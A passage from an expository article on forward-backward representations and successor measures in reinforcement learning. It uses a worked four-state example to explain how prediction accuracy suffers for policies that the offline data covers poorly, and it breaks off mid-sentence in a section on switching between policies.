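# Forward-backward representations and policy-conditioned successor measures: how well they predict policies the data barely covers

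## Background: predicting which states a policy will visit

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about agents that act over many steps, a successor measure predicts where an agent will spend its time, given its starting point and its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Forward-backward (FB) representations are neural-network models that learn successor measures for a whole family of policies at once, usually from a fixed set of recorded experience. Their appeal is that a user can specify a task after training and immediately get a policy for it. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, describe this ability, zero-shot reinforcement learning, as producing a good policy for a newly revealed task with no further learning or planning.

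The recorded experience usually comes from policies other than the one the user ends up with, so the predictions may be inaccurate. This problem appears even with a single policy and four states.

### States, policies and rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, such as a cell of a maze or a set of joint angles, and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state.

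A reward function r assigns each state a number, the reward the agent receives on arriving there. Later rewards count for less, because each extra step before a reward multiplies its weight by the discount factor γ, a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later has about a third of the weight. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

The Q-function, Q^π(s,a), is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and then following π. It satisfies a Bellman equation, a recursion in which the Q-value of (s,a) equals the expected value of the reward at the next state s′ plus γ times the Q-value of (s′,a′), where π chooses a′. An agent that has learned a Q-function can act quickly because each Q-value already includes the long-run rewards that follow an action. But a Q-function is specific to one reward function, so the agent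 has to learn a new one if the reward changes.

A model of the transition probabilities, by contrast, can be used to evaluate any policy for any reward, but each evaluation requires simulating or calculating forward. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review spanning machine learning and neuroscience, treats this as a trade-off between flexibility and computational efficiency, and places the successor representation between the two extremes.

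### From the successor representation to the successor measure

*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the successor representation to help a learner generalise across states. The representation treats two states as alike when similar states follow them. Dayan used a navigation task to show that temporal difference learning, which trains a prediction towards a target containing the prediction at the next step, can learn such a representation.

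The idea is to store expected visits instead of expected reward. For a finite set of states, in the form that Touati and colleagues use,

M^π(s,a,s′) = E[ Σ_{t≥0} γᵗ · 1{s_{t+1} = s′} | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A visit to s′ on the very next step adds 1, a visit one step later adds γ, and so on. The result is the expected discounted time in s′.

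In a continuous space this definition breaks down, since an agent will almost never hit a given point exactly and nearly every entry would be zero. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, extended Dayan's table to such spaces by treating it as a measure, which assigns an amount of time to each set of states and not to each point. For a set X,

M^π(s,a,X) = Σ_{t≥0} γᵗ · Pr(s_{t+1} ∈ X | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π).

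This is the successor measure. The agent is always somewhere, so the amounts over the whole space add up to 1/(1−γ).

A neural network cannot list a value for every set of states, so Blier and colleagues train it to output a density, the ratio of the successor measure to the data distribution ρ (how often each state occurs in the training data). Multiplying this ratio by each state's reward and averaging over states from the data gives the policy's value. FB representations model the same ratio as an inner product of two learned vectors. The ratio is defined only where ρ is positive. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) assumes that every state has positive probability under ρ, but a real dataset may well violate that assumption.

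The successor measure has its own Bellman equation:

M^π = P + γP_πM^π.

Here P gives the probabilities of the next state s′, and P_π gives those of the next state-action pair, with a′ drawn from the policy. The time an agent will spend in a set is the chance that it is there on the next step, plus γ times the time it will spend there from the next pair onwards. For a version that starts counting at the current state, Blier and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution. They also show that if you start with any guess and repeatedly apply the right-hand side, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, about 22 rounds are enough to cut the error to a tenth.

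No reward appears in the equation. It enters afterwards, through a second identity:

Q^π = M^πr.

For a finite set of states, this means multiplying the time spent in each state by the reward there and adding the results. It follows that M^π(s,a,s′) is the Q-value of (s,a) for a reward of 1 in s′ and 0 everywhere else. A successor measure therefore contains one Q-function for each possible target state, and the Q-function for any other reward is a weighted sum of these.

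### A four-state example

Take four states, S, M, L and R, and γ = 0.9. From S the only action, "go", leads to M. In M the agent can choose "left", which leads to L, or "right", which leads to R. Both L and R are absorbing: an agent that arrives there stays for good. (M is the middle state; the successor measure always carries its policy, as in M^π.)

Suppose the policy always goes right. Starting from (S, go), the agent is in M on the next step, which contributes 1 to M. It then moves to R and stays there, which contributes 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 to R. L gets 0, so the total is 10, as expected.

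Now suppose the behaviour policy, which produced the data, goes left 90% of the time. M still gets 1 unit, and the remaining 9 split in proportion to the choices, with 8.1 going to L and 0.9 to R.

| Starting pair | Policy afterwards | Time in M | Time in L | Time in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (S, go) | always right | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| (S, go) | behaviour policy | 1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| (M, left) | either | 0 | 10 | 0 |
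| (M, right) | either | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The Bellman equation relates the rows to one another. For the policy that always goes right, the time in R from (S, go) is 0.9 times the time in R from (M, right), or 0.9 × 10 = 9. The behaviour policy's next action is "right" only one time in ten, so its time in R from (S, go) is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9.

### Every reward, but one policy

Given the first row of the table, we can compute the value of (S, go) under a new reward without any new learning. For an agent that always goes right, the pair is worth 9 if the reward is 1 in R, and 0 if the reward is 1 in L instead. If the reward is −1 in M and 1 in R, the pair is worth 8. The environment and the policy have not changed, so the agent spends the same time in each state, and the reward only determines how much that time adds to or subtracts from the value.

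Applying the behaviour policy's row to the same rewards gives 0.9, 8.1 and −0.1. These values are correct for the behaviour policy but badly wrong for an agent that always goes right. They understate the time in R tenfold, and in the third case they make a profitable action look like a small loss. Knowing the reward exactly does not help, because the error is in the predicted visits.

Carvalho and colleagues list this dependence on the policy as the first limitation of the successor representation. They compare two agents in a small maze, one that moves at random and one that takes the shortest path to a goal. For one state on that path, the expected discounted time is 0.16 under the random policy and 0.66 under the optimal one. The random agent lingers near its starting point, and its expected discounted time in one nearby state is 5.97. The optimal agent spends no time in states off the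 path.

Picking the action that scores best under the behaviour policy's successor measure alone can give the wrong choice when later decisions remain. In the example, this method works at M. The last two rows of the table are the same for both policies, since nothing remains to decide after L or R, so with a reward in R the agent would correctly pick "right". It can fail one decision earlier, at S. Suppose S has a second action, "stop", which leads to a new absorbing state with a reward of 0.2 per step, and R gives a reward of 1 per step. Stopping has a value of 0.2 × 10 = 2, while going on and then turning right has a value of 9. But the agent stops, because the value of "go" under the behaviour policy's measure is only 0.9, as that policy usually turns left at M.

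Di Ventura and colleagues state that, in general, data containing every state and action are enough to recover the best policy for a reward if that policy is in the set under consideration and successor measures are available for the whole set. The same data are not enough with the successor measure of a single behaviour policy, because choosing the best-scoring action now does not change what that policy would do later. Di Ventura and colleagues add that the single-policy approach has still performed well in experiments. In the example, an agent could correct the mistake by computing the successor measure of its improved policy and choosing again, but it would need a new successor measure for every round of improvement and every reward.

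### Conventions differ between papers

The successor measure here counts visits starting with the next state, as in Touati and colleagues, and its total is 1/(1−γ). Several recent papers use the matching Bellman equation, including *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026). Blier and colleagues instead count from the current state. So do Touati and Ollivier (2021) in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, which introduced FB representations for whole families of policies, but they count state-action pairs rather than states. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, also start from the current state-action pair, and they multiply the measure by 1−γ to make it a probability distribution.

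| Counting from | Bellman equation | Total | (S, go), then always right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next state | M^π = P + γP_πM^π | 1/(1−γ) | M 1, R 9 | Touati and colleagues |
| current state or pair | M^π = I + γP_πM^π | 1/(1−γ) | S 1, M 0.9, R 8.1 | Touati and Ollivier |
| current pair, times 1−γ | M^π = (1−γ)I + γP_πM^π | 1 | S 0.1, M 0.09, R 0.81 | Zheng and colleagues |

In the last two equations, I is the identity, which counts the agent's current state as a visit. Scaling the measure to total 1 doesn't change which policy is best in the long run, but it does change the reported numbers. Zheng and colleagues keep the simple formula for Q, so their Q-values are also multiplied by 1−γ, which makes them a tenth as large in this example. When Carvalho and colleagues describe a successor measure with total 1, they divide by 1−γ to recover ordinary values. An absolute prediction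 error of 0.5 is therefore minor under one convention and large under another, but a relative error, such as a prediction ten times too low, is the same under both.

Papers sometimes mix the conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) defines the successor measure with a sum that starts at the current state, but then gives the Bellman equation for a sum that starts at the next state. Its training formula also starts at the next state, so the error is only in the definition.

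The next-state count also has a technical advantage in continuous spaces. Counting the current state puts a full unit of time on a single point, and Blier and colleagues point out that no smooth density can represent this spike. They suggest adding the spike by hand and learning only the rest. Counting from the next state leaves the spike out, although a deterministic environment produces a similar one a step later.

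### From one policy to many

Storing a separate successor measure for each policy is feasible only in toy problems. Di Ventura and colleagues test methods in a grid world with 104 cells and four actions. Even if the agent must pick one fixed action per cell, there are 4^104 possible policies, or about 4 × 10^62. Any practical method therefore has to use what it learns about one policy to make predictions about others.

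A further difficulty is that Touati and colleagues work offline. The agent cannot try actions itself and learns only from a fixed set of transitions (s, a, s′) that some exploration method recorded earlier. The Bellman equation makes this possible in principle, because the policy enters it only through the choice of the next action a′. The left-leaning behaviour policy still turned right sometimes, and those records are enough to establish where "right" leads. A learner can then put "right" into the equation at M and get the correct 9, even though the recorded agent mostly ended up in L.

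If that agent had never turned right, the records would contain no information about R, and any estimate for it would depend on how the model extrapolates. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which assumes that an unknown behaviour policy produced the data, warns of such extrapolation errors. Most real datasets lie between these two cases, with some actions common, some rare and some absent. We therefore need to find out whether one model can represent the successor measures of many policies, and how accurate each measure is when the data came from other policies.

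## The forward-backward representation

Blier and colleagues developed a compact model of the successor measure for one fixed policy. They give each starting state a vector F and each target state a vector B, and train both so that the inner product FᵀB approximates the measure's density. Touati and Ollivier extended the model to a family of policies by giving F the task vector z as an additional input.

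### Definition

An FB representation consists of two functions and a family of policies. F takes a state, an action and z, and returns a vector of d numbers. B takes a state and returns another vector of d numbers, and z itself has length d. For every z, two conditions must hold:

M^{π_z}(s,a,ds′) = F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′)ρ(ds′),

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s,a,z)ᵀz.

Here ds′ stands for a small region around s′, or for s′ itself if there are finitely many states. The first condition requires the model to predict correctly how much time π_z will spend in each state. The second defines π_z as the policy that, in each state, takes the action with the largest inner product of F and z. Ties can be broken arbitrarily.

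In Touati and Ollivier's original version, B takes a state-action pair. The version above, in which B takes only a state, comes from Touati and colleagues.

### What F, B and ρ each do

F(s,a,z) summarises the future of an agent that takes action a in s and then follows π_z. B(s′) summarises the ways of reaching s′. If their inner product is large, the agent will spend a lot of time in s′ relative to how often s′ appears in the data.

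Multiplying by the data distribution ρ converts this ratio back into an amount of time. This doesn't require a formula for ρ, because averages over the recorded states can replace it. But the right-hand side of the first condition is zero wherever ρ is zero. If the recorded agent in the four-state example never reached R, no choice of F and B could produce the 10 units of time that the policy that always goes right spends there after (M, right). Touati and Ollivier therefore remark that their theorem only makes sense if ρ covers every reachable part of the state space, since otherwise an FB representation may not exist. If R is rare in the data but not absent, the definition still works, but F and B are hard to learn accurately.

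F has to depend on z because different policies can visit different states after the same state and action. After (S, go), an agent that turns right spends 9 units in R, and one that turns left spends 9 units in L. With B fixed, a single vector F(S,go) can't produce both predictions.

B does not depend on z, so that one vector can encode a reward for all policies. If B changed with the policy, the encoding of the reward would change too, and a user would have to know the right policy before computing the vector used to find it. Zheng and colleagues describe B as compressing the information all policies share. F then has to express every difference between policies in the same d coordinates.

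F and B can take different inputs. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier gave F a stack of four screen images and B only the player's position on the screen. The model then predicts future positions instead of future screens, and the theory still holds for any reward that depends only on position.

### Why the chosen policy is optimal

When a reward function r arrives, the user computes its task vector,

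z_r = E_ρ[r(s)B(s)],

which is the average of B over the data with each state weighted by its reward. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the two conditions hold exactly, π_{z_r} is an optimal policy for any bounded reward r, and F(s,a,z_r)ᵀz_r is its Q-function. The proof for finitely many states takes four steps.

1. Start from the identity Q^π = M^πr and insert the first condition:

   Q^{π_z}(s,a) = Σ_{s′} F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′)ρ(s′)r(s′) = F(s,a,z)ᵀz_r.

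F does not depend on s′, so it factors out of the sum, and the remaining sum is z_r by definition. This holds for every z, so the model can evaluate any policy in the family on any reward.

2. Choose the policy whose name is the reward's own task vector, z = z_r. Its Q-function is F(s,a,z_r)ᵀz_r.

3. By the second condition, π_{z_r} takes the action that maximises F(s,a,z_r)ᵀz_r. It therefore maximises its own Q-function in every state. In other words, it is greedy for its own Q-function.

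4. The Bellman equation for this policy contains the term Q(s′,π_{z_r}(s′)). By step 3, this equals the maximum of Q(s′,a′) over all actions a′, so

   Q(s,a) = E[r(s′) + γ max_{a′} Q(s′,a′)].

   This is the Bellman optimality equation. For γ below 1 it has only one bounded solution, the Q-function of an optimal policy.

If an agent is greedy with respect to its own Q-function, it can't increase its expected return by changing its action in one state and then following its policy as before. In a Markov decision process, this means its policy is optimal. The agent that stopped too early at S in the earlier example was greedy with respect to the behaviour policy's Q-function, not its own.

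The theorem assumes exact predictions for π_{z_r}, even when the data covers that policy poorly. Touati and Ollivier also prove a version for approximate F and B, in which the bound on lost reward grows in proportion to the prediction error.

### The four-state example with three coordinates

The agent in the example can arrive in M, L or R but never returns to S, so d = 3 is enough for an exact representation. With coordinates ordered M, L, R, let e_s be the vector with a 1 in the coordinate for state s and 0 elsewhere, and set B(s) = e_s/ρ(s). Dividing by ρ(s) cancels the weighting in z_r, so z_r lists the rewards at M, L and R. F(s,a,z) lists the discounted time that π_z spends in each of these states.

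Suppose each recorded episode starts in S and lasts five steps. The first step leads to M, and the other four are spent in L 90% of the time and in R 10% of the time. The distribution ρ of recorded next states is then 0.2 for M, 0.72 for L and 0.08 for R, and B(R) = (0, 0, 12.5).

Now take a reward of 0 in M, 0.5 in L and 1 in R, so that z = (0, 0.5, 1). At M, the two actions have

- F(M,left,z) = (0, 10, 0), so Q(M,left) = 10 × 0.5 = 5,
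- F(M,right,z) = (0, 0, 10), so Q(M,right) = 10 × 1 = 10.

The policy π_z therefore turns right, so an agent that starts from S has F(S,go,z) = (1, 0, 9) and Q(S,go) = 9. The first condition also holds. The inner product of F(S,go,z) and B(R) is 9 × 12.5 = 112.5, and multiplying it by ρ(R) = 0.08 gives the 9 units of time in R.

Other rewards work in the same way:

| z (rewards at M, L, R) | Choice at M | F(S,go,z) | Q(M,left) | Q(M,right) | Q(S,go) |
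|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, 1) | right | (1, 0, 9) | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| (0, 1, 0.5) | left | (1, 9, 0) | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | right | (1, 0, 9) | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| (0, 1, 1) | either | (1, 9, 0) or (1, 0, 9) | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The last row shows that the model's optimal values are not linear in the reward. A reward of 1 in L alone gives (S, go) a value of 9, and so does a reward of 1 in R alone. With both rewards the value is still 9, not 18, because the agent can only go to one of the two states. The task vector for both rewards is the sum of the two separate task vectors, but the optimal values don't add up this way because F changes with z. Touati and Ollivier tested this kind of task by adding the B vectors of two equally rewarding targets, and their plotted paths show the agent reaching the closer one.

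F can also change abruptly when the reward changes slightly. If the reward in L falls from slightly above the reward in R to slightly below it, F(S,go,z) jumps from (1, 9, 0) to (1, 0, 9), while the Q-value hardly changes. Touati and Ollivier point out that successor measures of optimal policies are discontinuous in the reward, which complicates their proofs. Two nearly identical task vectors can therefore produce policies that visit entirely different states, and one of these policies may be common in the data while the other is rare.

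### Computing the task vector

If the user knows the reward as a formula, they can compute z_r by averaging r(s)B(s) over stored states. To reach a single target state g, they can set z = B(g). This omits the factor ρ(g) from the exact formula, but multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best. For the same reason, implementations usually restrict z to a sphere of radius √d, as *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. To reach g while avoiding certain states, Touati and Ollivier subtract a multiple of those states' B vectors from B(g).

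Sometimes the user has only examples of states and their rewards. In most of their experiments, Touati and colleagues computed z_r from 10,000 such examples. The examples must come from the same distribution ρ that defines F and B, or z_r will encode the wrong reward. Suppose the reward is 1 at L and 0.5 at R, so the agent should turn left. If the user averages over examples drawn equally from M, L and R, z_r is about (0, 0.46, 2.08) instead of (0, 1, 0.5), and the agent turns right. R is rare in the data, so B(R) is long, and equal sampling gives it far too much weight.

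Touati and Ollivier give a correction for this case:

z = E_ρ[BBᵀ] · (E_test[BBᵀ])⁻¹ · E_test[r(s)B(s)],

where E_test averages over the new examples. This amounts to fitting the reward as a weighted sum of the coordinates of B and then averaging the fitted reward over the original data. It is exact when the reward really is such a sum, as every reward on M, L and R is here, and it gives back (0, 1, 0.5).

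### A definition that refers to itself

F appears in both conditions. It determines what π_z does, and it must also predict which states π_z will visit. Changing F can change the policy, and therefore the states F must predict. The definition is thus a fixed-point equation, and a solution is an F that makes correct predictions for the policies it produces.

It is not obvious that such an F exists. In the example, we avoided the circularity because each z is a list of rewards. We could first find the best policy for those rewards, write down its visits as F, and then confirm that F selects the same policy. Touati and Ollivier use this construction to prove that an exact representation exists for any finite environment if ρ is positive everywhere and d is at least the number of state-action pairs. If B takes only states, d only needs to be at least the number of states. A smaller d generally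 gives only an approximation.

The proof does not give a practical way to find F, since it assumes someone has already solved the planning problem for every reward. A learning method has to start from an inaccurate F, which defines the wrong policies, and improve the predictions and the policies together.

### Many representations, the same predictions

An exact representation is never unique. Take any invertible d × d matrix C and define

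B′(s) = C B(s),  F′(s,a,z) = (Cᵀ)⁻¹F(s,a,C⁻¹z).

The task vector of each reward changes from z_r to C z_r, and F′ first applies C⁻¹ to undo this change. C and its inverse cancel in the inner products, so the predicted visits, the Q-values and the policy for each reward stay the same, although each policy is now labeled by C z instead of z.

The individual coordinates of z therefore have no fixed meaning. Touati and colleagues remove some of this freedom by training B so that E_ρ[BBᵀ] is close to the identity matrix. Without this, training could scale F up and B down indefinitely, since only their product matters. In the example, the normalised version is B(s) = e_s/√ρ(s), and the rewards (0, 0.5, 1) now have the task vector (0, 0.42, 0.28). The coordinate for L is larger than the one for R, even though the reward at R is twice as large. The agent still turns right, because F has changed too.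 F(M,right,z) is now (0, 0, 35.4), and multiplying the unrounded values of 35.4 and 0.28 still gives 10. Even then, rotating all the vectors gives another valid solution, so a task vector computed with one trained model is meaningless in another unless the two share coordinates.

z must change along with F and B, or two models can make identical predictions and still define different policies. If we return to the original coordinates and exchange the second and third coordinates of F and B without changing z, every inner product FᵀB stays the same, so the predicted visits for each z do not change. But with z = (0, 0.5, 1), the score of "left" at M is now 10 and the score of "right" is 5, so the agent turns left.

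Zheng and colleagues use a rotation of this kind to show that the convergence argument for a single policy fails for FB. That argument relies on each application of the Bellman equation bringing any two guesses closer together. In the exchange above, the two sets of predictions start at distance zero. After one update, the first model predicts 9 units in R from (S, go) and the second predicts 9 units in L, so the distance has grown. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether FB training converges.

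### The relation to successor features

Successor features are an older way of predicting the future without a reward. The user chooses a feature function φ, which describes each state by d numbers, and the model learns their expected discounted sum:

ψ^π(s,a) = E[ Σ_{t≥0} γᵗ φ(s_{t+1}) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π ].

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s)ᵀw, then the Q-function is ψ^π(s,a)ᵀw. Universal successor features extend this to a family of policies, where the policy for z picks the action that maximises ψ(s,a,z)ᵀz. By the same argument as before, the policy with z = w is optimal for that reward.

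Every exact FB representation contains successor features. To see this, multiply the first condition by B(s′)ᵀ and sum over s′:

Σ_{s′} M^{π_z}(s,a,s′)B(s′)ᵀ = F(s,a,z)ᵀE_ρ[BBᵀ].

The left-hand side is the expected discounted sum of B along the agent's path. If E_ρ[BBᵀ] is invertible, multiplying by its inverse shows that F(s,a,z) gives the successor features of

φ(s) = (E_ρ[BBᵀ])⁻¹B(s).

With the normalised B, F gives the successor features of B itself. In the example's original coordinates, φ(s) is e_s, so summing the features counts discounted visits, which is how we built F.

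A similar calculation explains the name "backward". Multiplying the first condition by F and averaging over the starting pairs in the data shows that B(s′) is, up to a matrix factor, the average of F over these pairs, with more weight on pairs from which π_z spends more time in s′. Touati and Ollivier call B(s′) predecessor features because it describes a state by what comes before it.

The relation does not hold in reverse, because correct successor features can leave out most of what an agent does. For example, if the only feature is 1 in L and 0 elsewhere, its successor feature for (M, right) is correctly 0, because the agent never visits L. But if we use this 0 as F, then FᵀB predicts no time in any state, although the agent spends 10 units in R. Even φ = ψ = 0 satisfies the definition of successor features, though it contains no information about the environment. F = B = 0, however,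 is not an FB representation, because the predicted times have to add up to 1/(1−γ).

A method based on successor features therefore needs a separate way to choose φ, such as picking features by hand or learning them with another objective. Touati and colleagues tested ten choices and found that the results depended heavily on which they used. FB learns F and B together from the single requirement that they predict the successor measure. This requirement is stricter because it covers time spent in every state, including states the recorded agent seldom reached.

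## Which policies the model can be asked about

An FB model gives a successor measure for every z, and so for infinitely many policies. But many ordinary policies, including the behaviour policy in the four-state example, have no z. Even when a policy has one, users of the model have to be clear about what they want it to predict.

### Predicting visits and scoring rewards

For a policy π_z, the product F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′), multiplied by ρ(s′), gives the expected discounted time the agent spends in s′. The formula from the optimality proof, F(s,a,z)ᵀz_{r′}, shows how well π_z would do on a reward r′, which need not be the reward that z encodes, because the z inside F selects the policy while z_{r′} separately selects the reward.

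In the original coordinates of the example, z = (0, 0.5, 1) gives the policy that turns right, with F(S,go,z) = (1, 0, 9). A different reward, −1 at M and 0.2 at R, gives z_{r′} = (−1, 0, 0.2). From (S, go), the policy scores −1 + 1.8 = 0.8 on this reward and 9 on its own, though the agent visits the same states in both cases.

Having two separate slots matters most when the new reward favours different behaviour. Suppose L gives a reward of 1 and R gives 0.2. An agent that keeps turning right scores 1.8. If we put the new task vector in both slots, we get 9, because the model then evaluates the policy that turns left. For an existing controller that keeps turning right, the correct prediction under the new reward is 1.8.

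*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) had already separated the policy from the task for successor features, where ψ(s,a,z)ᵀw scores policy z on task w. As *Robust Successor Features* (2026) notes, setting z = w gives the older universal value function, a Q-function that takes a task as an extra input and returns values under the best policy for that task.

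Errors in the predicted visits carry over to the scores on other rewards. *TD-JEPA* (2025), a related method that also keeps the policy index separate from the reward vector, gives a bound on the resulting score errors. For the worst reward of limited size, the squared error in the values, averaged over the policies, is at most twice the successor-measure loss. The model can still be badly wrong about a single policy because the bound applies only to the average.

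The task vector can also lose information about the reward, because d numbers cannot represent every reward. Touati and Ollivier point out that the model treats a reward uncorrelated with B as zero. Suppose a smaller model gives L and R the same vector b. With the data from the example, a reward of −1 at L and 9 at R has the task vector (0.72 × −1 + 0.08 × 9)b = 0, so the model predicts a value of 0 for every policy. The true values from (S, go) are 81 for always turning right and −9 for always turning left. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) attributes this kind of "reward blurring" to the linear map from rewards to task vectors, and replaces that map with a nonlinear one.

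### Policies that have no z

If F and B are exact, π_z is optimal for the reward that z encodes. The family therefore contains only policies that are optimal for some encodable reward. Where several policies tie, it contains only the one that the tie-breaking rule picks.

If the reward can depend on actions, this restriction excludes no deterministic policy in principle. Borsa and colleagues construct a suitable reward by assigning 0 to the action the policy takes in each state and a fixed negative number to all other actions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal for some reward, and that a deterministic policy can be the only optimal one.

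In the common version of FB, however, B takes only states as input, so it can encode only rewards on states. If the example had a second junction N with the same choice between L and R, a person might habitually turn left at M and right at N. This habit is optimal only if L and R are equally rewarding, and then every other combination of turns is optimal too. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves more generally that, with rewards on states, a set of optimal policies must imply coherent preferences between outcomes. But the habit implies preferring L to R at one junction and R to L at the other.

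FB cannot represent random policies, even when rewards can depend on actions. A policy that sometimes turns left at M and sometimes right can be optimal only if both turns are equally good, and FB then picks one of them. So no z represents the behaviour policy, which turns left 90% of the time. The nearest policy in the family always turns left. For a reward of 1 at R, that policy scores 0 from (S, go), while the behaviour policy scores 0.9. More data would not reduce this error, because the model's prediction is correct for a different policy.

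Mixing the successor measures of the two deterministic policies, 90% to 10%, would give the right answer here, but only because the agent decides once. In general, a mixture of two successor measures describes an agent that picks one policy at the start and sticks to it, not one that chooses again at every junction.

Some requests cannot be expressed as a single reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that there are sets of acceptable behaviours that no reward on states and actions captures. "Turn the same way at both junctions" is a simple example, because any reward that makes both left-left and right-right optimal also makes left-right and right-left optimal. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a single reward can express a trade-off between several rewards only if the trade-off is a weighted sum.

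A policy that changes its goal midway has no z if its actions depend on something the state doesn't record. For example, if someone walks down a corridor to fetch a key and then walks back, which way they walk in the corridor depends on whether they already have the key. Unless the state includes this, no rule based only on the current state can reproduce the behaviour.

When a user has recordings of an expert but no reward, the usual approach, as described in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026), is to choose the z that minimises a measure of the gap between π_z and the expert. If the remaining gap is large, the successor measure of π_z may predict little about the expert. *Lever* (2026) avoids the restriction to policies of the form π_z by computing an index for any stored policy from its successor features, averaged over a fixed set of reference states. The trajectories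 it needs come from training or, for policies composed from others, from their Q-functions when these are available. The method works well only if the offline data captures the behaviour in question.

### Feature weights and goal states

Universal successor features index a policy by the reward weights for which it is optimal. Borsa and colleagues tested them in a simulated 3D room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The features record which type of object the agent has just collected, so z consists of four weights, one per type. The family covers policies that are optimal for any combination of positive and negative weights on these objects. It does not cover a policy that patrols the walls, for example, because someone has to choose the features in advance, and these record only object collection.

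Borsa and colleagues trained on four tasks, each rewarding one type of object, then tested on new combinations of them, w′. They scored several candidate policies on w′ and, in each state, took the action with the highest score under any candidate, a method called generalised policy improvement. Using the four training policies and the policy for w′ as candidates clearly beat using the policy for w′ alone. Surprisingly, all five sometimes did worse than the four training policies alone, especially when w′ contained negative rewards. Borsa and colleagues think prediction errors for the policy for w′ are a very likely cause. When they drew z from a wider range during training, the policy for w′ alone almost caught up. A policy made for a different task can therefore be more useful than the policy for the task at hand if the model predicts it better.

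Goal-conditioned methods index policies more narrowly, by the state to reach. Di Ventura and colleagues note that this makes the task space the state space itself. A user can't ask for a policy that reaches a goal while avoiding some other state. FB includes goal-reaching policies as the special case z = B(g). Borsa and colleagues also describe an earlier model with goal-conditioned successor features that was trained to score each goal's policy only on that same goal.

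### Policy codes

Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, index policies without any reward. They start from the fact that every successor measure in an environment satisfies the same linear equations, which balance the time spent in each state against the flow into it. It follows that

M^π = Φw^π + b,

where Φ and b depend only on the environment and w^π is a list of weights for the policy. In the example, the time in M, L and R from (S, go) is (1, 0, 9) + w(0, 1, −1). Setting w = 0 gives the policy that turns right and w = 9 the one that turns left. The behaviour policy, which has no z in FB, has w = 8.1. With w = 10, the agent would spend −1 units in R, so the method has to exclude weights that produce negative times.

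To learn Φ and b, Agarwal and colleagues generate a large collection of deterministic policies, each with a numerical code. The code and the current state seed a random number generator, which picks the action. The codes have no other meaning. Given a reward, an optimiser searches for the weights w with the highest return among those that keep all times non-negative. A user who wanted to ask about a particular person's habit would first have to fit w to that habit.

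Agarwal and colleagues report that their method earns a higher average return than FB in all four of their continuous-control environments. The lead ranges from 40 points for a simulated cheetah (626 against 586) to 94 for a walker (689 against 595). These figures measure how well the method maximises rewards but don't test its predictions for arbitrary policies. For these experiments, Agarwal and colleagues also split Φ into two factors, which they acknowledge reduces what it can represent.

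### Random policies: soft FB

*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) extends FB to stochastic policies. Soft FB adds a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the agent's choices, and π_z picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, including the bonus.

In the example, a reward of 0.22 at L and 0 elsewhere gives "left" a value of 2.2 at M and "right" a value of 0. Since e^2.2 is about 9, the agent turns left nine times out of ten. So z = (0, 0.22, 0) now represents the behaviour policy, and F(S,go,z) = (1, 8.1, 0.9). With a reward ten times as large, the agent would almost always turn left. The length of z therefore controls how random the policy is. Bagatella and colleagues rescale z to fit inside a ball, with the uniformly random policy at the centre and deterministic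 policies at the surface.

They prove that for any differentiable objective that depends on the agent's visits, some z comes as close to the optimum as desired. The proof assumes exact training, and they note that reaching every stochastic policy would take infinitely many dimensions. The proof also allows rewards on state-action pairs, whereas the practical version of B takes only states as input. With rewards on L and R alone, soft FB would turn left with the same probability at M and at N, so it could not reproduce the habit of turning opposite ways at the two.

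To imitate an expert, Bagatella and colleagues sample 1,024 values of z and keep the one whose predicted visits best match the expert's. In a toy environment where the agent picks a point and stays there, soft FB scored 0.79 on imitating a random expert and FB scored 0.67. On a simulated walker, the mismatch with a noisy expert's states and actions, measured by KL divergence, was 1.48 for soft FB and 9.40 for FB. The gap was almost the same for a deterministic expert (1.53 and 9.43), so the expert's randomness does not explain the gap. The two methods were about equal on the walker when only states were compared.

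The search also depends on accurate predictions. Bagatella and colleagues found that the product FᵀB often estimated the visits poorly. When they trained a separate generative model to predict the visits, soft FB's average score over seven toy objectives rose from 0.63 to 0.89.

### Switching between two policies

Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, deal with policies that change course. Their index consists of a subgoal w, a policy π_w that heads for it, and a policy π that takes over on arrival. They prove that ordinary successor measures already contain the answer:

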